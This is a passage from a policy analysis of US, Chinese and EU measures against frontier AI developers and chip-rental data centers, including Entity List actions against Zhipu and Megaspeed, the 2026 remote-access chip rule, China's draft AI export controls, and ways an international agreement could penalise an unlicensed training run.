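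Monthly totals could not separate these causes, but records of individual purchases might. If the listing mattered most, refiners would drop the two listed companies and keep buying the same country's oil from unlisted sellers. If the tariff led the government to act, purchases from both kinds of seller would fall, probably first at state-owned refiners, which follow government instructions more readily. The dates on the contracts would show whether refiners had cut their orders before the listing. It would also help to know whether the refiners' banks refused the payments, because a refusal would have ended the purchases whatever the government wanted.

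## US penalties on foreign AI developers and their computing suppliers

The United States has penalized both companies and countries to keep Chinese companies from training advanced AI models on American chips. Training such a model takes thousands of specialized chips, often for months. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the chips can rent time on them in a data center abroad. Washington has therefore acted against some developers, companies that rent out computing power, and chip shipments to the countries where the data centers are.

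### Developers on and off the Entity List

BIS put Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. In March it added about 80 more organizations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that officials concluded the academy and another Beijing organization had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy responded that it was a private nonprofit research institution and that the decision had no factual basis.

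The March notice also named six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that BIS had listed in 2023. Some of them had helped Inspur get around that listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Officials took about two years to list these next names, a delay called *d* in the earlier calculation.

Zhipu kept making models after its listing. Twenty-two months later, on November 23, 2026, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. It was also working on GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Zhipu claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. No one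 knows how good its models would have been without the listing.

The listing probably affected Zhipu less than it seems, because the United States already required a license to send the most advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. Zhipu could also still rent computing capacity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is a service and so falls outside the export rules, which cover goods, software and technology. A listed developer that lost the right to buy an American server could therefore still rent time on one in Malaysia.

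DeepSeek, whose cheap model startled the technology industry in January 2025, is not on the list. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, cites anonymous sources who said that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Commerce Department never published the decisions. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to get American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

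According to the same sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS listed nobody between October 2025 and November 23, 2026, when it named seven companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were not among them.

BIS stopped listing companies by name around the time of the Busan truce, although it still had the authority to do so. The truce also led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The argument that penalizing companies causes little diplomatic trouble held for a metals trader in Dalian but not for DeepSeek, because by then China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

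Delaying a listing does the least harm when the company is well known, since American suppliers hardly need a list to be wary of DeepSeek. One of Reuters' sources said the more important omissions were little-known Chinese firms that had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, because an American exporter might not know what those firms did. Another said officials had identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

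Still, staying off the list may have given DeepSeek an advantage in buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) eased the review of applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. An unlisted developer can seek a license under that policy, while a listed one usually faces a presumption of denial.

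Although Washington had held back from penalizing DeepSeek, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the news by accusing the United States of abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*.

### The threat against Moonshot

Moonshot came under threat in July 2026, after its Kimi K3 model drew worldwide attention for strong performance at a low price. American officials accused it of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies object when rivals distill theirs without permission. Semafor reported that the White House believed Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model.

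Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had built an internal system for distilling American models at scale without being noticed. He also said it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had additional computing power in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that companies that illegally copied American AI could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, according to Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

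VOA reports that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. That denial does not cover the servers or the computing power in Thailand. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, and OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. The two American companies hold the records that could settle the matter, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

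Moonshot has more to lose than most of the suppliers in the earlier cases. In July it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months and expected to be valued at about $50 billion in a funding round before then. An asset freeze would stop Americans from buying the shares, while an Entity List entry might only frighten investors. By late November, four months after the threat, the United States had not listed Moonshot.

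Listing a company is also a poor way to stop distillation. A developer needs only accounts to query the rival model, not shipments, and the model's owner can find and close those accounts. Semafor's technology editor argued in July that the remedy was for American companies to strengthen their defenses. Officials can still penalize a company that gets through those defenses if they can show that it did.

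### Megaspeed, Apex and the missing footnote

BIS ended its long pause by listing suppliers of computing power. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented out access to them. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, was a customer of Megaspeed and also funded it. BIS listed both on November 23, along with Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and four affiliated companies.

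A Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times traces the connection through Singapore's company records. In June 2024 Apex prepaid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million for services, secured by shares in Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed's recorded imports of Nvidia servers began within a week of that payment. It went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, and rented much of the computing power to Alibaba. Someone close to Alibaba described the prepayment as an ordinary deposit of the kind rental companies collect before buying chips.

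For years Washington allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they could not buy, so the payments are consistent with either lawful or illegal business and don't show that any chip reached China. BIS did not claim to have proved that any did. It based all seven listings on the risk of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and says it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that American officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing rejects and Reuters could not verify. BIS did not give this allegation as a reason for the listing.

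The Commerce Department had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company's equipment with help from Singapore's police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that month, after Commerce asked for its sales records, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. In the meantime, Nvidia's ban covered its own sales, but a reseller that had not heard of the ban could have supplied Megaspeed in good faith. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and had announced no charges by late November.

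None of the seven entries carries the Footnote 4 label, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods derived from American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that without the label, the listing had essentially no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these processors, and a chip made in Taiwan does not fall under American export rules merely because an American company designed it. BIS had given the label to earlier Chinese targets over advanced AI chips, and McGuire thought that officials had either forgotten it here or left it out to narrow the penalty.

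Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate US foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers the most powerful AI chips, wherever they are made or sent. A Megaspeed order for them therefore needs a license, which BIS will presumably refuse because the company is listed.

This answer looks right for advanced chips, since BIS kept that separate rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November, as Morrison Foerster confirms. McGuire's point holds for less powerful foreign-made processors, networking chips and other equipment, which Megaspeed might still buy freely. These would not replace the best chips, but they could help keep an existing data center running.

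Actions by the two host states, Malaysia and Singapore, may matter more to Megaspeed than the footnote. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise all data center operators in the country not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. That could affect equipment Megaspeed already has, which no American export rule can take away, but the effect depends on whether operators follow the advice, which is not an order. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating and was in talks with the American authorities. He said he did not want Singapore "used and abused as a conduit" around American controls.

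Apex's parent company can still buy whatever the general rules on Chinese companies allow. Restoring the Affiliates Rule would not change this, because the rule would not extend a listing to a listed firm's owner. Alibaba could in principle rent through a different subsidiary, but the other measure BIS adopted that month would stop it, because that measure applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

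### The November rule

After Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began ranking regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many data centers in those countries served Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts the trade.

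Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, with an exception for preapproved buyers. This is a selective state-level penalty. For example, chips for a Microsoft data center in Johor can still ship without a license, but chips for a Malaysian competitor's data center there need one.

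The second part applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that gives access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, so Apex would be covered even if BIS had never listed it.

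A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an older but still powerful chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it rates about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model.

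Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s in a Malaysian data center and 400 in a Thai one, and neither center has other Chinese customers. The Malaysian center provides about 7.9 million units and the Thai one about 6.3 million, so both are under the limit. But if the two centers are networked to share work, the rule adds their totals together, and the combined total of about 14.2 million requires a license. A developer could stay under the limit by renting from many separate centers, but a single large training run is hard to split among computers that are not closely connected.

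The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center that serves a Japanese bank starts renting the same machines to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner must get a license. The rule applies to access through an intermediary and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), to cases where someone else uses the machines to train a model for a Chinese company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

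Operators that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. BIS has said it will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the first decisions will show whether the rule amounts to a near-total ban, a paperwork requirement, or something in between.

This test solves much of the renaming problem because it covers a new company with a Chinese parent from the day the company opens, but it cannot uncover a hidden parent. BIS expects suppliers to obtain records showing how a data center checked the ownership of its customers. If the center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Front companies can still lie to the data center, much as OMM's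 partners in Thailand and elsewhere concealed whom they worked for. But a customer that rents thousands of chips for months is harder to overlook than a trader buying one crate of accelerometers.

The new rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not. Its announcement also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS claims that some rental deals were already illegal because a 2023 rule barred sending chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Data center operators can fairly reply that BIS had told them computing services were outside its rules.

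Foreign firms had some warning. In May 2025 BIS said that training a model for a Chinese company could put a foreign firm on the Entity List if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That warning was narrower than the present rule. The claim about past deals still matters because Dechert, in *New AI Export Controls* (2026), expects it to make existing data centers a priority for review.

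BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements on chips or a lower standing under the export rules. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the current list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. In 2007 the Emirates rushed to pass an export law to stay off a similar list. Malaysia and Singapore have less to gain by acting, because they are already on this list and BIS's summary does not include a way to get off it. Their quick moves against Megaspeed may have been an attempt to avoid harsher measures.

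### Delays reported so far

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so by November 26, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. That person also said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

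The chip rule's effect on GLM-5.5 is still a forecast, and the rule is unlikely to have caused the delay so far. It had been in force for only a week, and it lets existing services continue until February 17. Some data centers may have dropped Chinese customers as soon as the rule appeared, but nobody has reported that any of them dropped Zhipu. Defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI, or the ordinary slippage of a large project, are better explanations.

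The account of the safeguards is more believable because it implies that Zhipu was relying on distillation, which someone friendly to the company would have little reason to invent. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and an outside obstacle is a more comfortable explanation for a missed date than an engineering failure.

If that person is right about the chip rule, Zhipu still depended on rented American chips nearly two years after it was added to the Entity List, which would confirm how much the list had left unrestricted.

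The claim about Moonshot is even weaker evidence because it is conditional. If the company loses all its overseas computing power, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of about six months, which would delay the successor to Kimi K3. But BIS may grant some licenses, and Moonshot could keep whatever access falls under the threshold. People close to the company might also want the rule to look damaging, either to win relief or to prepare investors for a later release.

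Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that limits on rented chips and defenses against distillation affect different stages of model development. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, so limits on rented chips mainly delay the next flagship model. Post-training refines the model for particular tasks, often with data generated by other models, so defenses against distillation slow that stage and the smaller updates between flagships.

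His distinction suggests how to tell next year whether the chip rule or the American developers' own defenses are delaying Chinese models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers with Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to run their models on its Ascend processors. If the chip rule is the cause, Moonshot's and Alibaba's largest models should be delayed more than Zhipu's and DeepSeek's after February. If the delays instead matched how much each company had distilled, that would point to the American developers' defenses. Four companies make a small sample, and outsiders know little about who distilled what.

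One early sign is that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Data centers in Asia were also looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A loss of Chinese customers would lower prices, but so would new supply, and one month's change is not enough to separate the two effects.

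In the longer run, the outcome depends on Huawei. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers, and said China still struggles to make enough of them. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks developers already used to domestic chips will have a head start and that the shift to them could leave the Chinese industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. Penalties that push a company to replace American chips give Washington less to threaten it with later, but the company benefits only if the replacements work.

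## Which approach could reach a frontier AI developer under an international agreement?

The penalties on Zhipu, Megaspeed and others enforce American rules, which the US government can change on its own. An international agreement would need penalties that many states accept in advance. No agreement limits AI training yet, so the record on weapons suppliers is the closest guide to how such penalties would work. Compared with those suppliers, AI developers are easier to stop before they finish a model but harder to penalize usefully afterward.

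### How a developer differs from a parts dealer

Washington sanctioned hundreds of companies over trade with Russia, and new ones kept replacing them. There are far fewer frontier AI developers. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters, from three companies: Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba. An enforcement agency could track every such company by name. But a government with three leading developers will value each of them more than it would a metals trader, and Russia protected the sanctioned companies it considered important.

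Developers also need chips whose production depends on a handful of countries. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that both American and Chinese regulators have used, would take 30,000 Nvidia H100s about 97 days if they averaged 40 percent of their top speed. That requires a large data center, whereas a dealer in accelerometers can work from a small office.

A new name is therefore less useful to a developer that hasn't yet trained its model. The developer can register a new company in a day, but that company still has to find 30,000 chips, which gives a chip supplier or data center time to ask who owns it. Once training ends, this obstacle disappears. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so the developer can transfer it to a new company more easily than Li Fangwei moved his graphite business.

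The harm from a published AI model is also harder to undo than the harm from missile parts. Customs officers can seize a crate of accelerometers, and a missile program that uses up its stock must buy more, so even a late penalty may stop the next shipment. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, others can download them and run the model on their own machines (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), and no penalty on the developer can recall those copies. The State Department took three to four years to penalize some suppliers to Iran, and even a four-month delay would be too long to stop the 97-day run.

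The last difference is how much control the home state has. Beijing could plausibly deny knowing what a trader in Dalian was selling, but that would be harder with a developer whose models are famous, especially now that Beijing proposes to license their export.

### China's claim over its developers' models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of exports that it bans or restricts. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main rule for large models. A company would need a license to export a model's core technology, such as its weights, source code or architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

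- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test by October 20, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the four models that meet the second. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking body and counts usage and training efficiency as well as performance. A fairly weak model could therefore qualify by being popular.

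Other entries depend on the data used in training. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require a license for those trained on "important data". Regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) notes an exception where important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer meets further conditions.

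Under the proposal, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but since October 16 companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies.

The AI controls are much looser for open-source models. They do not apply to technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release. The ministry offers an "automatic authorization" for restricted technology that a company wants to open-source, though it has not published all the details. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

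That exemption does not suit an agreement meant to prevent harm. A Chinese company would need a license to sell its weights to one foreign bank, which could promise to guard them, but could expect near-automatic permission to release them to everyone. The exemption makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to protect trade secrets, which a published model's weights no longer contain, and to keep the foreign users that open models have attracted. But the ministry's stated aims are broader and include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

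Beijing has already exercised authority over a company that moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The new registration rule also requires companies to report any transfer of control over listed technology to a foreign owner.

The draft is therefore good evidence that China claims power over what its developers send abroad. It is weaker evidence that China claims power over training, because a developer that built a dangerous model and kept it in China would export nothing. The United States claimed a similar power over model weights in a January 2025 rule with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

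### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for imposing consequences on governments. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, for having and enforcing rules that meet a common standard. The standard might require a government to license any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train such models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not serve an unlicensed developer.

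Member states would enforce the certificate by banning imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refusing to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. In the terms used for weapons suppliers, this is a state-level penalty, which an uncertified country's government could end by fixing its own rules.

Aviation offers a working model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government falls short of international standards. Governments that fail can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. Trager and colleagues would similarly let a small state hire their proposed international AI organization to inspect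 its developers, leaving the state to punish violations. This would suit poor transit states that cannot afford enforcement, although few frontier developers are likely to settle in them.

The plan deals cleverly with states' reluctance to punish violators. States usually leave punishment to others, because each wants the benefit of a penalty without the burden of imposing it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to decide collectively to avoid it.

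They concede that this could unravel if an important market left. If the organization refused to certify the United States, every other member would have to either lose its own certificate or ban products that rely on American AI, which could include much of the software its companies use. Many would prefer to leave, and each departure would make the next one easier. The Bush administration would not block $12 billion of Chinese imports over NORINCO, and a ban on American AI would cost most countries far more relative to their size.

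Nuclear and aviation agreements largely avoid this problem because the strongest states want much the same thing. For example, all the recognized nuclear powers would rather no other state had the bomb. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the leading states' interests in AI diverge more. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, which might keep those states in the agreement but would also give them a say over their own certificates. Their plan also excludes military AI. Customs officers cannot tell which model wrote a program, and Trager and colleagues expect import rules to be harder to enforce for software than for physical goods.

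### Controlling the chips

Several proposals from 2025 rely on the supply of chips instead of access to markets. One of them, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), calls for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal depends on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which are key producers of chips or their inputs.

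A threat to withhold chips works only on a state that is receiving them. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as China tried to build its own supply. Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. If he is right, the agreement would have little left to withhold from China and would have to offer it chips as a reward for complying.

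*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing controls built into the chips. Chips would need licenses to run offline, and a regulator could revoke those licenses. A chip could also shut itself down if it exceeded a cap on its operations. This comes closest to a company-level penalty that works without the home state's help, because the developer's chips would stop wherever they were. But it would reach only chips built with such controls, not those already installed or any that a government makes for its own developers. Governments would also have to trust whoever could switch off their data centers, and Beijing is unlikely to give an American company or agency that power.

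The most ambitious plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict AI development until conditions no longer made it catastrophically dangerous. Its export controls would apply mainly to states outside the agreement, and pressure on those states would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The paper acknowledges that governments lack the political will for this and proposes starting with confidence building and transparency. Sanctions might also work too slowly, since those on Iran took years to produce a bargain and a state close to building superintelligence might need only months to finish.

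Washington's attempts have sorted countries by how much it trusts them. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* describes a draft of the January 2025 rule, and the final figures may have differed. Under the draft, close allies faced no strict limits, China and Russia remained barred, and every other country could import chips equal to up to about 32,000 H100s in 2025. A data center company could exceed its country's cap by meeting strict American security standards, including yearly outside audits. Because a company could qualify whatever its government did, the exception gave governments little reason to improve their own rules.

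The United States and nine partners have formed a group that might one day run a broader scheme. On November 15, 2026, they announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint work against smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed it, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. The declaration protects its members' technology but does not limit what their developers may build.

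### Europe's fines on foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act penalizes developers directly. It covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include breaking the act's rules on such models and refusing to give the Commission information or access to a model. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

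For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be €300 million. The maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover under €500 million, including young developers with large investors and few sales. As adopted in 2024, the act delayed these fines until August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to build an enforcement record.

By Ruys and Ryngaert's reasoning, European fines on foreign AI developers have a stronger legal basis than American fines on foreign banks, because the developers have chosen to offer their models in Europe. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe will probably change its model to stay, but one that earns nothing there can ignore a fine that Europe has no easy way to collect. If that developer has published its model's weights, the Commission can press it and European websites to take them down, but copies will remain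 in use elsewhere.

The act also would not serve the imagined agreement's main purpose, since it does not forbid anyone to train a large model. It excludes systems that companies market exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in other countries' AI rules, and notes that governments often do not publish the separate rules for such systems. A developer working for its own defense ministry could therefore fall outside both the EU's rules and the proposal by Trager and colleagues, which covers only civilian AI.

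Fines on Chinese developers could also bring retaliation. In July 2026 China added 14 EU entities to its export control list in response to an EU listing decision, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. That dispute did not concern the AI Act, but it suggests that the EU would have to weigh the possible harm to its manufacturers before fining a company like Alibaba.

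### When the home state is the United States or China

The leading developers are American and Chinese. Their governments can impose heavy penalties on almost anyone else and can withstand most penalties in return. Each government can also veto a Security Council resolution against itself. That leaves four possible sources of pressure.

The United States can press China through its control over chips and access to dollars, and through the Entity List. It has already used much of its power over chips, and it avoids sanctioning China's largest banks because doing so would harm its own economy.

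China can press the United States by restricting mineral exports. Its tighter controls are paused until January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Its penalties on individual companies give it less leverage. In June 2026 it added ten American entities, including drone makers and defense contractors, to its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Listing an American AI developer would do little direct damage, since American developers sell little in China.

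The European Union can fine either country's developers or close its market to their models. But it defended its own companies weakly in the dispute over Iran, so Washington has reason to doubt that it would penalize an American developer over the US government's objections.

Finally, the chip-producing states could in principle refuse to supply either side. Nvidia depends on Taiwan's factories, so a Taiwanese refusal would hurt American developers more than anything Beijing could do to them. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its weapons, and Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so these states are more likely to help the United States penalize others than to penalize it.

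So the United States and China would have to restrain each other, and they have only begun to discuss how. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of mid-November, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that a human must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks mentioned this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so it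 will not accept penalties for violating such regulation.

### A banned training run

To see where each kind of penalty would fail, suppose that 40 states have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without a license from their home government. A private lab in state A, a member, starts an unlicensed run on 30,000 H100s that will take 97 days. On day 30, another member notices the data center's electricity use.

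The member must first prove the breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that timely enforcement depends on verification, and warns that a party in breach may refuse to cooperate. If A keeps inspectors out, the refusal may be the only evidence available by day 97, so the agreement would need to treat refusal itself as a breach. Much of the planning does not go beyond verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, examines how Washington and Beijing could check on each other but leaves enforcement out of its scope.

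**Penalizing the lab.** If the lab rents its chips in state C, officials there can order the data center to cut it off, and the run stops that day. The closest precedent is Malaysia's nonbinding advice to data centers about Megaspeed. The lab would keep its model, about 31 percent trained, and could resume training wherever it found enough chips.

If the lab owns its chips and keeps them in A, a listing by a foreign government would cut off spare parts, new chips and American suppliers, but the installed chips would keep running. An asset freeze would frighten investors and might stop a lab that was about to sell shares, as Moonshot was, but a freeze would do much less to a lab that A's government was willing to fund. A listing might also come too late, because the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting its equipment, and this run has 67 days left.

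**Penalizing state A.** Under a certification plan, members would suspend A's certificate, stop buying its AI products and stop selling it chips. If reaching that decision took another 30 days, 37 days of training would remain. If A were small and dependent, it would probably give way in that time, as the Emirates did in 2007, and its government could end the run by switching off the power. Otherwise the run would finish, because the chip ban would affect only A's next model. The penalty would also hurt A's other AI companies and their customers, and each member would have a reason to ask for a waiver.

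**Penalizing A's companies until A acts.** Members could instead refuse chips to A's whole AI industry until its government stopped the run. The government would then weigh those companies' losses against the value of the new model. The condition for ending the penalty matters as much as its size. Inspectors can confirm that 30,000 chips have gone idle but not that nobody kept a copy of the weights, so a demand for proof of deletion would repeat the mistake of the Russian space law, which required a president to vouch that there had been no secret transfer. The deadline would also have to fall before day 97. If the lab finished and published the model, A could not take it back, though it could still prosecute the lab's executives, which might deter the next lab.

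All three responses are weakest when A is the United States or China. If the lab were Chinese, Washington could seize its dollars and press Malaysia or Thailand to cut off its access to any chips it rented there, but it could not reach a data center full of Huawei processors in China. If the lab were American, Beijing could bring back its mineral controls, but those would take months to hurt an AI company and would first hurt chip makers and weapons factories that had no part in the breach.

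Either government could also respond by letting its own developers start the same kind of run. The proposal to prevent superintelligence describes leaders facing this choice, weighing the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the system themselves. Threatening to do this requires no certificate, court or sanctions list, and both governments would believe the threat. But carrying it out would end the agreement and expose the other 38 states to the danger they had signed it to avoid.
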